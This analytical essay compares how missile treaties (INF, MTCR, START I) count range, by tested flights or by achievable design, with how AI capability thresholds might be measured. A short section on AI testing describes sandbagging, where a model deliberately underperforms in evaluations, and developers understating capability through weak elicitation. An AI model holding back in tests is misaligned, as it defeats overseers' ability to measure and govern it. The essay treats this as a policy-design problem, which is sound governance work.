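# Tested or achievable range: what missile treaties suggest for AI capability thresholds

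## Why a limit on performance must say how performance is counted

Arms control agreements often limit missiles by range, the distance from launch to impact. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which began the same year, asks its members to refuse nearly all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. AI developers and governments have begun to write similar limits, under which certain duties or prohibitions apply once a model performs at a stated level. Applying any such limit requires a performance figure, and a single missile or AI model can yield many. A missile that has flown 450 km in tests might be able to fly 600 km. Under a 500 km limit, its legality depends on which figure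 the rule counts.

### What fixes a missile's range

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone. China's DF-3, a single-stage missile, burns for about 140 seconds. Fetter (1990), in *A Ballistic Missile Primer*, calculates range from three quantities at burn-out, the moment the engine stops: speed, altitude and angle of flight. Speed matters most. A missile needs a burn-out speed of about 3 km per second to fly 1,000 km and about 5.4 km per second to fly 4,000 km.

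Where the speed comes from is the business of the rocket equation. Leaving out gravity and air resistance,

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (mass at lift-off ÷ mass at burn-out),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The propellant and the engine determine the exhaust speed. The ratio of masses depends on how much fuel the missile carries and on its payload, the warhead or other cargo. The payload is part of both masses, but it makes up a far larger share of the second. A DF-3 with a payload of two tonnes weighs 67.5 tonnes at lift-off and, after burning 61.4 tonnes of propellant, 6.1 tonnes at burn-out. Take one tonne off the payload and the lift-off mass falls by 1.5%, the burn-out mass by 16%. The ratio rises from 11 to 13, which is worth about 0.4 km per second. Fetter calculates a maximum range of 2,800 km with two tonnes aboard, 3,400 km with one, 4,400 km with none, and only 1,800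 km with five. This is the payload-range trade-off: a missile carrying less weight flies farther.

A missile's range also depends on its trajectory. For a given burn-out speed, it flies farthest at one angle, which is 45 degrees for short ranges and flatter for long ones. At any other angle, the same missile with the same payload lands short of its maximum range.

The 3,800 km range that Fetter calculates for a half-tonne payload assumes that the missile survives the flight. He warns that changing the payload by a large amount is not simple, because it moves the missile's centre of mass and so affects its stability in the air. A lighter missile also accelerates harder on the way up and heats up more on the way down.

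A cruise missile is more like a small pilotless aircraft. It has wings, its engine runs for most of the flight, and its range is how far it can fly on one load of fuel. That distance varies with speed and altitude. In *Long-range Nuclear Cruise Missiles and Stability*, Lewis and Postol (1992) used a simple model of the nuclear version of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, to estimate how far it could fly in a straight line under different conditions. At sea level, they estimated a range of 2,650 km at three quarters of the speed of sound (Mach 0.75) and 3,330 km at Mach 0.55. At an altitude of about 6 km, the missile goes farther at the higher speed, 4,550 km compared with 4,000 km. Continually adjusting to the best speed raises the range at that altitude to 4,600 km.

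The official American figure was 2,500 km, lower than any of these. Lewis and Postol explain it as an "operational" range that allows for detours around defences, a fuel reserve and low flight. Flying high saves fuel, but the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Cruise Missile Basics* points out that it also makes a missile easier for radar to track. A commander may well not want to use the flight path that gives the longest range.

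"What is the range of the Tomahawk?" has several correct answers, and a limit of 3,000 km would apply to the missile under only some of them. The manufacturer's figure does not settle which answer to use. The MTCR *Annex Handbook* (2017), a US government guide for export control officials, cautions that a missile's inherent capability "may differ significantly from manufacturers' specifications". A rule has to specify a payload, a path, a speed and a height, and whether a calculation is enough or the missile must have flown the distance. A *tested-range rule* counts the greatest distance a missile has flown in a test, and an *achievable-range rule* counts the greatest distance its design allows, whether or not it has flown that far.

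### The INF Treaty and the MTCR

The INF Treaty, signed in Washington on 8 December 1987 and in force from 1 June 1988, banned the possession of ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Each side had to destroy its existing missiles, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, and neither could produce or flight-test new ones. The deadline for destruction was 18 months for missiles with ranges up to 1,000 km and three years for those with longer ranges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the ban covered both nuclear and conventional warheads but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The range limits don't correspond to any physical threshold, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The technical side of missiles* treats the range class as a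 political bargain between two states. The treaty used a tested-range rule for ballistic missiles and an achievable-range rule for cruise missiles. It ended in 2019, after a long dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729.

The MTCR covers missile exports, not possession. Seven states founded it in 1987 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and it now has 35 members. It aims to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each government decides on its own export licences. The strictest guidelines apply to Category I, which covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km, along with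 their major subsystems. Members start from a strong presumption that they will refuse these exports. Category II covers other systems that can reach 300 km, whatever their payload, and many components. Governments have more latitude over Category II exports.

For its first fifteen years, the regime had these numbers but no definition of range. The Arms Control Association reported that members agreed to add a definition, with methods of calculation, at a 2002 meeting in Warsaw. It also reported that without one, it had been unclear whether the regime covered certain missiles.

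### One AI model, several scores

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI performance at which a rule's duties or prohibitions begin. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives, without endorsing it, a sample rule that the training of a large model should stop if its offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level, "as measured by some objective benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring, but it may not specify how hard testers must try to get the model to solve them.

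*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance in a test. Testers can reword the instructions, allow the model more computing time for each answer, let it attempt a task repeatedly, or train it further on similar tasks. They can also place it in a *scaffold* (or harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A scaffold can let a model run a program it has written, read the error message and correct the mistake, whereas without one it can only write the program out. Of these methods, only further training alters the model.

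Suppose a developer must lock down any model that solves at least 50 of 100 security tasks. Model A has a one in five chance of solving each task on each attempt. If the testers allow one attempt per task, it solves about 20. If they allow k attempts and count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, its expected score is 100 × (1 − 0.8^k), which is about 49 for three attempts and 59 for four. The same model is therefore expected to score below the threshold with three attempts and above it with four.

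Model B has a four-in-nine chance of solving each of 45 of the tasks and no chance of solving the other 55, so it also solves about 20 on the first attempt.

| Attempts allowed per task | Model A, tasks solved | Model B, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 31 |
| 3 | 49 | 37 |
| 4 | 59 | 41 |
| 10 | 89 | 45 |

A regulator who has seen only the single-attempt scores cannot tell these two models apart, though one reaches the threshold with a little more effort and the other never does under this test. Similarly, a missile whose longest test flight was 450 km can fly at least that far, but its maximum range is unknown.

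Whether it is fair to count the best of four attempts depends on the task. Someone breaking into a computer system can usually see whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't, so the best of four is close to what that person gets from the model. Four different medical diagnoses are much less useful to a patient who cannot tell which is right. Model B's ceiling of 45 also depends on its scaffold. A scaffold with better tools might give B a chance at twenty of the tasks it now cannot solve, and then B could cross the threshold as well.

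*Under-elicitation* is testing that measures less than a model can do. It may come from haste, a small budget or lack of skill. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance in a test, whether the developer chose it or the model itself holds back.

### What has been shown, or what could be achieved

A limit can count either the performance a system has shown in tests or the performance it could achieve. A test flight has a date and a distance, which gives two governments that distrust each other something definite to argue from. It also shows that the missile stayed intact over that distance, which a range table cannot show. The case for counting achievable performance is that the danger comes from how a system is used. A state at war has no reason to stop at the distance it flew in peacetime, and the users of an AI model need not keep to the testers' budget. Which measure a limit should use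 depends on whether the achievable figure is determinate, who can establish it, and whether tests can be arranged to hide it.

A missile's achievable range is close to a single, determinate figure. The tanks hold a fixed amount of propellant, so once a rule specifies the payload and the path, physics determines the distance. Fetter calculated the DF-3's range with a short formula and again by solving the equations of motion numerically, and the results agreed closely. An AI model has no comparable fixed limit, because a tester can always allow another attempt, another hour of computing or a better scaffold, perhaps one that nobody had written at the time of the test. Nor can any equation predict a model's score on security tasks from its design with anything like the reliability of the rocket equation. Model A's expected score climbs towards 100 as the attempts multiply, even if the last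 few are absurdly expensive, so "what it could achieve" is not a useful figure until someone specifies how much may be spent.

Outsiders have been able to estimate missile ranges surprisingly well. Fetter could calculate the DF-3's range because China was selling satellite launches and had published data on its CZ-1 launcher, whose first stage is the DF-3's booster. Very little was public about Israel's Jericho II, so he worked backwards from the orbits and estimated masses of two satellites, launched on a rocket that many observers believed was related to the missile, and used typical values where data were missing. Outsiders can also observe test flights, and Baker lists radar tracking of them among the ways Washington and Moscow checked each other's compliance. AI models, by contrast, are tested on computers that the developer owns or rents. Other people learn the result if the developer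 publishes it, and can check it only if the developer gives them access to the model.

A government can conceal a missile's full range by flying it with a heavy dummy payload, a part-filled tank or an unusually steep path. Under a tested-range rule, such flights keep the legal figure low, but the government never sees the missile perform at full distance. Under an achievable-range rule, they gain the government nothing, provided that whoever applies the rule knows the design. An AI developer can get the same effect by putting less effort into elicitation, and it gives up less, because it can run the full-effort test in private the next day without being detected by radar. Sandbagging by the model itself, which holds back during the test, has no equivalent in missile testing, and a developer who is trying to report an honest score may not notice it.

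## Counting the range shown in flight tests

The INF Treaty's tested-range rule is one sentence in paragraph 4 of Article VII, and it covers only ballistic missiles. Summaries sometimes apply it to all missiles. The day after the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987) printed an abridged text that combined two rules. It gave a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance tested, "as defined by standard-mode flying until fuel exhaustion". The words about fuel come from the rule for cruise missiles, whose range the treaty based on their design.

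### Article VII(4), clause by clause

The treaty's definitions sort missiles by "range capability", which in ordinary English means how far they can fly. But under Article VII(4), in the full text hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a ballistic missile's range capability "shall be considered to be the maximum range to which it has been tested". The words "considered to be" make this a legal convention, so the tested distance counts even if both governments are certain that the missile can fly farther.

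"Maximum" means that the longest flight determines the range, even if later flights are shorter. The sentence doesn't specify a payload or trajectory, and a single flight is enough to establish the range.

The rule applies only to a missile "not listed in Article III". That article names eight types that the two sides already had, which the treaty banned regardless of their test records. In the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which asked the Senate to approve the treaty, the State Department explained that Article VII(4) supplied the criteria for all other missiles. These were mostly missiles that nobody had built yet.

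The end of the paragraph divides the banned range into two classes: "shorter-range" missiles, up to 1,000 km, and "intermediate-range" missiles, above that.

A new ballistic missile that has never flown has no tested range, so it belongs to neither class. It is still legal after a 450 km flight, but a 600 km flight makes it a shorter-range missile. That flight is itself a violation, because Article VI forbids either side to flight-test shorter-range missiles. So for new ballistic missiles, the treaty worked largely as a ban on certain flights.

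### One flight counts for every copy

Under Article VII(2), if one missile is shorter-range or intermediate-range, so is every missile of its type. Without this rule, a government could fly one missile 900 km, scrap it, and keep the other two hundred on the grounds that none had flown beyond 450 km. Similarly, under Article VII(1), once a government has flight-tested or deployed one missile to deliver weapons, all missiles of that type count as weapon carriers, so the government cannot relabel some of them as research rockets.

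Launchers follow the same pattern. Under Article VII(7), when one launcher has test-fired a ground-launched missile, all launchers of that type count as tested for the job. Under Article VII(8), a launcher that has held or fired a particular type of missile makes every launcher of its own type a launcher for that missile. (An exception for fixed test launchers later mattered in the 9M729 dispute.)

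Under these rules, a government that conducts a single long flight can outlaw a whole stock of its missiles and the vehicles that carry them. The rules also depend heavily on the word "type", which the treaty's article of definitions doesn't define.

### Why count tests at all?

Rival governments find it hard to agree on how far an adversary's missile could fly. The Pershing II was the weapon that worried Soviet leaders most. Before the INF Treaty, the Soviet military put its range at 2,500 km, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024) gives the real range as 1,800 km, which was not enough, so the Soviet estimate was nearly 40% too high. The US government disclosed the lower figure in the early 1980s, but Soviet diplomats in Washington apparently never believed that the Americans would build a missile that fell short of Moscow.

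If a treaty had limited achievable range to 2,000 km, the United States could have shown that the Pershing II complied only by disclosing details of its motors, masses and propellant, and Soviet experts might still have doubted those details. Under a tested-range rule, the government that built the missile can keep its design secret. It also knows that only a test flight beyond the limit would break the rule, so a rival's calculations cannot put it in violation.

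The INF Treaty protected each side's ability to observe the other's missile flights. It restricted concealment and prohibited each government from interfering with the other's "national technical means", the treaty term for reconnaissance satellites and other monitoring equipment that a state operates on its own.

An untested range is also a poor basis for a war plan. Chekov reports technical problems in nine of the Pershing II's 18 test launches. This argument is strongest when the untested part of the flight is long or the payload is very different from the one tested. It is much weaker near the limit, because a missile that has flown 480 km several times will very probably fly 520 km, and a general could plan on it. Anyone who adopts a tested-range rule should expect some systems to perform a little above the threshold and set it with that in mind.

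The INF negotiators also relied on more than flight tests. The first stage of the Soviet SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile, looked like the first stage of the banned SS-20. The treaty allowed that one similar stage, prohibited any others, and gave American inspectors a permanent post at the gates of the Votkinsk plant, where Soviet workers had assembled both missiles. A factory can produce banned missiles for years without anyone flying them, so the treaty needed a rule about hardware as well as one about flights.

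### Warheads and missile defences

START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, extended the method to other quantities. Its annex of definitions, which FAS also hosts, measures a ballistic missile's range from its launch point to the landing point of a reentry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere. It defines launch weight as the maximum "demonstrated during flight tests". The phrase "a type, any one of which" recurs and has the same effect as the INF type rules. For example, a single missile with a launch weight above 106 tonnes makes its whole type "heavy".

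Warheads were the harder problem, because satellite images cannot show how many are under a missile's nose cone. Article III of START I therefore counted each missile of a new type as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles that any missile of that type had carried in a flight test, however many were actually aboard.

The obvious way to cheat was to test with one warhead and later load several, so the negotiators added a floor. It applied to new types that carried one reentry vehicle, and to new types that used an existing design of multiple-warhead front section. For these, the count could not be lower than

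0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type,

rounded down. Throw-weight is, roughly, the load that the missile can send on its way. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kg, tested with one reentry vehicle of 110 kg, would count as carrying four warheads, since 480 ÷ 110 is about 4.4. The floor brings some achievable performance into a rule about tests, and it does so with a formula that both sides had accepted in advance.

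START I also gave each side a better view of the other's tests. A missile in flight radios back measurements of its performance. With limited exceptions, Article X of the treaty prohibited hiding these measurements by encrypting the signal, jamming it, or recording the data aboard for later recovery.

Missile defence raised a similar question. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range, "strategic" missiles. It allowed "theatre" defences against shorter-range ones, provided that neither side gave them the ability to stop strategic missiles or tested them in that role, but it did not define the boundary between the two. At Helsinki in March 1997, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to base the boundary largely on the targets used in tests. In September their governments, together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed statements that prohibited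 testing a theatre defence against a target missile that travelled faster than 5 km per second or farther than 3,500 km.

If the interceptor itself flew no faster than 3 km per second in tests, keeping to those target limits was enough to make the system legal under the ABM Treaty. For faster interceptors, the target limits still applied, but the statements left open whether the system complied. So the negotiators accepted test results as enough to show compliance only for slower interceptors, which were less able to stop a strategic warhead. The statements never came into force, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

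### The Oka, banned by name

A rule that counted only the range shown in flight tests would probably have spared one of the missiles in Article III, the Soviet army's SS-23, or Oka. FAS's *SS-23 SPIDER* describes it as a replacement for the Scud B that could fly 400 km instead of 300 and took less than 30 minutes to prepare and fire instead of about 90. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records the Soviet view that the Oka had never flown 500 km in a test and was in the treaty because the United States insisted. The missile reference site Missilery.info puts its longest test at 400 km and adds that the treaty documents gave no range for it. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 200 Okas in 1989.

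The Americans held that the range of the Oka (SS-23) exceeded 500 km. Chekov gives 400 km as its declared maximum but notes that upgrades could have increased it. The Americans also had a military reason to want it eliminated. The State Department told the Senate that the SS-12 and SS-23 could carry out many of the same missions as the intermediate-range missiles. The negotiators listed the Oka in the treaty, so they did not have to agree on its range.

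The two sides also avoided agreeing on why the Oka was listed, which caused trouble within two years. Chekov writes that some Russian experts believe Moscow gave up the Oka in return for an American promise to stop work on new short-range nuclear weapons, including the Follow-on to Lance, a missile with a planned range of 450 km. Washington took the listing as an admission that the Oka could fly more than 500 km, and considered itself free to build any missile with a range below that.

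In May 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev complained to the US Secretary of State, James Baker, that the Americans were still pursuing a replacement for the Lance missile. A diplomat from the 1987 talks on the Oka replied for Baker that the United States had agreed not to have a system with the Oka's range, which she put at more than 500 km, but that the talks had not covered a replacement for Lance. Gorbachev remarked that some Okas still existed. Two days later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly threatened to suspend their destruction. The Americans canceled the new missile in 1990, but Chekov attributes that to the collapse of the Soviet position in Europe.

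The Oka is a difficult case for relying on tests alone. If the Soviet account of its flights is right, the treaty's range criterion would not have covered a missile that one party thought too dangerous to leave out. But a rule based on achievable range might have been no easier to apply. The two governments would have had to decide which payload to assume and whether to count possible upgrades, and they already disagreed about the existing missile. Naming the Oka in the treaty produced a definite result, and a sentence recording what each side was giving up would have prevented much of the later quarrel.

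### The RS-26 and its one long flight

A government can keep a missile's tested range low by avoiding long flights. Russia's RS-26, also called Rubezh, raised the opposite suspicion, that one very long flight had taken an intermediate-range missile out of the treaty. The test record below comes mainly from *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (Rehbein and Swegle, 2025), with other figures from CSIS's *RS-26 Rubezh* and FAS's *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington*.

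| Date | Route | Distance | Reported payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Plesetsk towards Kura, on the Kamchatka peninsula | Failed within 10 km | Not reported |
| May 2012 | Plesetsk to Kura | 5,700 km (Rehbein and Swegle) or 5,800 km (CSIS, FAS) | One light warhead (CSIS); possibly a dummy of equal mass (Rehbein and Swegle) |
| October 2012 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | About 2,000 km | Heavier than in May (CSIS) |
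| June 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | About 2,050 km | New "combat equipment" |
| December 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | About 2,000 km | Several warheads |
| March 2015 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | About 2,000 km | A warhead that hit its target; number not reported |

The flight of May 2012 put the RS-26's maximum tested range above 5,500 km, so under Article VII(4) it was not an INF missile, and later 2,000 km flights could not make it one. But if Russia had flown the 2,000 km route first, that flight would have been a forbidden test of an intermediate-range missile.

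The margin was only 200 or 300 km, about 4 to 5% of the limit. On Fetter's figures for the DF-3, roughly a quarter of a tonne of extra payload cuts that missile's range by 5%. The RS-26 is lighter, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how easily a heavier load could have brought the range back below 5,500 km. Rehbein and Swegle ask whether the same missile could have flown an intercontinental distance with several warheads, each with its own small motor. They write that "one payload's ICBM may be different payload's IRBM", meaning that a missile may be intercontinental with one load and intermediate-range with another. Article VII(4) doesn't resolve this because it sets no payload. The omission is odd compared with START I, which measures a bomber's range with exactly 7,500 kg of weapons aboard, though it also sets no payload for measuring a missile's range.

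There is an innocent explanation for the short flights. After the test of June 2013, FAS pointed out that countries sometimes fly intercontinental missiles over short distances. The US Navy had fired a Trident II only 2,200 km, although it can travel well over 7,400 km. Russia appears to use the Kapustin Yar route when it wants to test payloads against missile defences. The American government also seems to have accepted the legal result. In a compliance report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the State Department calls the missile "the RS-26 ICBM" and distinguishes it from the cruise missile that it accused Russia of building illegally.

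According to Rehbein and Swegle, Russia also chose the inland route to keep the flights away from foreign intelligence, especially the ships that monitor Kamchatka. Other governments knew roughly how far the missile had flown, but the payload was harder to establish, and the public evidence on it consists mostly of Russian statements and press reports. That evidence is too weak to show that the RS-26 was an intermediate-range missile in disguise, but it does show a defect in the rule. A drafter could fix the defect by counting a long flight only if the missile carried the heaviest payload planned for service, though somebody would then have to verify the payload.

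Russia never had to defend the RS-26 in a formal dispute. CSIS reports that the missile was classified as intercontinental under New START, the 2010 successor to START I, because of the 2012 flight. But Russia postponed the exhibition it had planned for American inspectors and never rescheduled it. In 2018 an unnamed source in the Russian defence industry said the government had dropped the RS-26 from its armament plan to pay for another weapon.

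### Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024, Russia struck a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a ballistic missile that carried six warheads. The missile flew about 800 km, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Kremlin Threatens European Countries Could be Oreshnik's Next Target*. Vladimir Putin called it Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile. A Pentagon spokesperson said it was based on the RS-26, but Ukrainian military intelligence thought it probably came from a different programme, Kedr.

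Rehbein and Swegle would not be surprised if Oreshnik combined features of both. An analysis in The Insider argues that Oreshnik must derive from an existing missile because Russian industry lacked the resources to develop an entirely new one. It concludes that Oreshnik's two stages are almost certainly the first two stages of the Yars intercontinental missile, and it also cites Ukrainian assessments that Kedr was the RS-26 under a new name. Oreshnik therefore seems likely to be related to the RS-26, though how much the designers changed is not publicly known.

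By then the INF Treaty had been over for five years, so the strike broke no range limit. Had the treaty still been in force, Oreshnik's legality would have depended on the meaning of "type", which the drafters left undefined. If Oreshnik is an RS-26 with a new payload, it belongs to a type that has flown 5,700 km, and Russia could have deployed it legally, even though Russia's president describes it as an intermediate-range missile. If it is a new type, a test flight of 800 km would have been enough to ban it.

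Under START I, a long-range missile counted as a new type if it differed from an existing type in its number of stages, its kind of propellant, its launch weight or length by 10%, or its first-stage diameter by 5%. It also counted if its throw-weight was 21% greater and the length of its first stage had changed by at least 5%. Even with those criteria, outsiders would struggle to classify Oreshnik. Rehbein and Swegle think the RS-26 most likely had two stages, but they also cite a Russian journalist who said it had three.

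## Counting the range a design could achieve

The INF Treaty's flight-test rule suited two governments that had promised not to fly certain missiles and could watch each other's launches. A government that buys missiles abroad may have made no such promise. It can buy a missile that has flown only with a heavy warhead, fit a lighter warhead and fire the missile much farther. Others may not learn of the longer range until a war. The seller decides once, before shipping the missile, and has no dependable way to undo the sale.

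If export officials counted only test flights, a manufacturer could also test its missile with the heaviest warhead it can lift, then sell the missile as a short-range weapon. Under an achievable-range rule, officials base the range on the hardware the buyer receives.

### How the MTCR defines range and payload

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the list of goods that members have agreed to control, gives the regime's definitions at the front. Item 1.A.1 covers rockets, including space launchers and the sounding rockets that carry instruments into the upper atmosphere. Item 1.A.2 covers unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Both items are in Category I, which has thresholds of 500 kg for payload and 300 km for range.

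Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, traces both numbers to the fear of nuclear missiles. Intelligence agencies estimated that a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least 500 kg, and the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history, had a range of 300 km. The rule's payload figure is therefore based on the weight of a nuclear bomb the buyer might build, regardless of the warhead the seller supplies.

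Range, in the MTCR Annex, is the maximum distance that a system is "capable of travelling in the mode of stable flight", projected onto the Earth's surface. Four technical notes fix the conditions:

1. The figure depends on the design, with full tanks. A missile that always flies half-fuelled still counts as if someone had filled it.
2. Operational restrictions and other outside constraints make no difference. If a drone has fuel for 800 km but its radio link fails after 150 km, its range is 800 km.
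3. A rocket flies whichever trajectory takes it farthest, in a standard atmosphere with no wind.
4. An unmanned aircraft flies one way, at the speed and height that use the least fuel. A reconnaissance drone that can go out 400 km and come home has a range of about 800 km, since a drone on an attack need not return.

Members added the definition of range in 2002, after a dispute over the sale of a cruise missile called Black Shaheen. The definition of "capable of" is older. The *MTCR Handbook*, from about 1998, gives it in almost the same words as the current Annex. Equipment is capable of a task if it is suitable for it, even if nobody has configured, modified or specified it for that task. The Annex gives the example of a memory circuit built to military specifications, which is "capable of" operating in a guidance system. Likewise, a rocket can be capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km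 even if its makers designed it for something else.

Payload is everything a vehicle can carry or deliver that isn't used to keep it flying. On a drone this includes cameras, the frames that hold them and recovery parachutes, as long as removing the frames and parachutes wouldn't weaken the structure. Suppose a drone carries 350 kg of cameras, 100 kg of removable frames and 80 kg of removable parachutes. Its payload is 530 kg, enough for Category I if it can also fly 300 km, even though it has never carried a weapon.

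Under the Annex, governments must also consider the ability to trade range for payload when they review an export. The 2017 MTCR handbook gives the example of a space launcher built to put satellites of less than 500 kg into orbit. Its advertised payload is too small for Category I, but the same rocket might carry well over 500 kg to a range of 300 km, because a satellite in low orbit travels at nearly 8 km per second, several times the speed a missile needs to fly that far.

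### A rocket sold as a 255 km missile

This idealised calculation uses an invented rocket with 4,000 kg of propellant, a 1,000 kg structure and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second (m/s). Gravity and air resistance reduce its speed by 800 m/s while the engine burns. Its range is the square of its burn-out speed divided by g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). This is how far a stone thrown at that speed and at 45 degrees would travel over flat ground without air resistance.

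| Step | 1,200 kg payload | 1,000 kg payload | 500 kg payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass at lift-off: 4,000 + 1,000 + payload | 6,200 kg | 6,000 kg | 5,500 kg |
| Mass at burn-out: 1,000 + payload | 2,200 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Lift-off mass ÷ burn-out mass | 2.818 | 3.000 | 3.667 |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 1.0361 | 1.0986 | 1.2993 |
| Speed gained: 2,300 × logarithm | 2,383 m/s | 2,527 m/s | 2,988 m/s |
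| Burn-out speed: speed gained − 800 | 1,583 m/s | 1,727 m/s | 2,188 m/s |
| Range: burn-out speed² ÷ 9.81 | 255 km | 304 km | 488 km |

This rocket is in Category I because it can carry 500 kg for 488 km, even if its manufacturer flies it only with a 1,200 kg warhead and truthfully advertises a range of 255 km. Removing 700 kg raises the burn-out speed by 38%, and since range grows with the square of speed, the range nearly doubles. The rocket flies more than 300 km with any payload lighter than about 1,015 kg, so a buyer would not need a particularly light warhead to exceed that distance.

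The formula leaves out the curve of the Earth and the distance covered during the burn, and it uses the same 800 m/s for losses whatever the payload. These simplifications are unlikely to change the result here. With a 500 kg payload, the losses would have to reach about 1,270 m/s, over 50% more than the formula uses, before the range fell to 300 km. If the formula had given 310 km, an official would need a proper simulation and good data on the design.

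With no payload, the formula gives a range of 858 km. A design's maximum range is therefore not a useful measure until a rule fixes the payload, and the MTCR does so only for Category I. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, an older US handbook chapter, explains that Category II sets no minimum payload because chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter than nuclear weapons, which need a certain minimum of material to explode.

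### China's M-11

China and the United States had this argument over the M-11. According to Wolfsthal, China built the missile mainly for export, and its reported range was 280 km with an 800 kg payload. Chinese officials maintained that this range put it below the MTCR's limit. The Americans answered that it would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload.

The American claim required only that cutting the M-11's payload by 300 kg would add 20 km, or 7%, to its range. In the idealised example, going from 800 kg to 500 kg adds 34%. The M-11 had different masses, so the 34% does not apply to it, but the gap between 7% and 34% is wide enough to make the American claim very plausible.

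In August 1993, the United States imposed sanctions on China over the transfer of M-11 components to Pakistan. The two governments settled the matter, at least on paper, on 4 October 1994. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) announced that Washington would lift the sanctions and that China would stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles with the "inherent capability" to carry 500 kg for 300 km. A missile would count if it could generate enough energy for this, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertized combination of range and payload". China's promise went further than the MTCR, whose members apply only a presumption against such exports.

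China had agreed to the principle, but Wolfsthal points out that its officials never conceded that the M-11's inherent capability brought it under the limit, and that their statements conspicuously omitted the missile's name. He also doubts that definitions were the main cause of the dispute. He thinks Beijing worried less about ballistic missiles than about advanced combat aircraft, which the MTCR doesn't cover, and that it may have sent the components to Pakistan in response to an American sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan. A better definition of range would have removed one Chinese argument for the exports, but not the motive for them.

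The present definition differs from the 1994 test in requiring "stable flight", not just enough energy. As Fetter warned about the DF-3, a much lighter payload can upset a missile's balance, so a missile with enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km might still tumble on the way. Whether it counts under the present definition depends on how much modification the official assumes. Larger fins might fix the problem, but the buyer would then arguably be flying a different design from the one it bought. The MTCR handbook supports a broad reading, since it mentions extra propellant and "other modifications" as ways to gain range, but it has no official standing within the regime. The Annex itself refers to the system's design characteristics, which suggests that the missile should be judged as delivered.

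### Buyers' promises, motors and engines

A seller could instead ask the buyer to promise not to change the warhead. For any item that could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the MTCR's guidelines (reprinted in the MTCR handbook) require the buyer's government to promise to use it only for the stated purpose and not to modify or copy it without consent. Members rarely approve Category I exports. When they do, the exporting member must get a binding undertaking from the buyer's government and take responsibility itself for how the buyer uses the item.

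These promises supplement the range calculation and do not change its result. That seems right for missiles, because technicians can swap a warhead inside a building, out of view of satellites, and a government at war may not care what it once promised a supplier. The guidelines accordingly call for particular restraint with Category I exports "regardless of their purpose".

The regime also covers parts, and the MTCR Annex rates rocket motors by total impulse, which doesn't depend on payload or flight path. Category I includes motors and engines that are usable in a Category I rocket and have a total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is the thrust added up over the whole burn, and it equals the exhaust speed multiplied by the mass of propellant. The invented rocket's total impulse is 2,300 m/s × 4,000 kg, or 9.2 million newton-seconds, more than eight times the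 limit. At the same exhaust speed, a motor with 480 kg of propellant would reach the limit. A manufacturer can't get around it by putting such a motor in a heavier missile with a shorter range, because a system that contains a Category I item is also Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate the item.

For jet engines, the Annex partly relies on test results. Category II includes turbojets and turbofans above a certain thrust that also meet limits on fuel consumption, weight and diameter. The thrust that counts is the maximum the manufacturer has demonstrated under standard conditions at sea level. The risk of cheating is probably smaller here than with missiles, since understating an engine's thrust would put off ordinary customers. The Annex also lists any engine designed or modified for a controlled missile or drone, whatever its thrust.

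MTCR members exempt piloted aircraft, although the *MTCR Handbook* observes that any airplane with enough range and payload can serve as an unmanned one once it has the right guidance or remote controls. The MTCR Annex does cover software specially designed for such conversions. Wolfsthal thought Western governments were unlikely to agree to limit piloted aircraft, though he considered the aim worthy. The line between a missile and an aircraft is thus partly a political choice, and the achievable-range rule applies only to systems classed as missiles.

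MTCR members can make its controls legally binding through their own laws. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) implements them alongside other international export controls. The list is part of a regulation that applies directly in every EU member state.

### The INF Treaty's clause on cruise missiles

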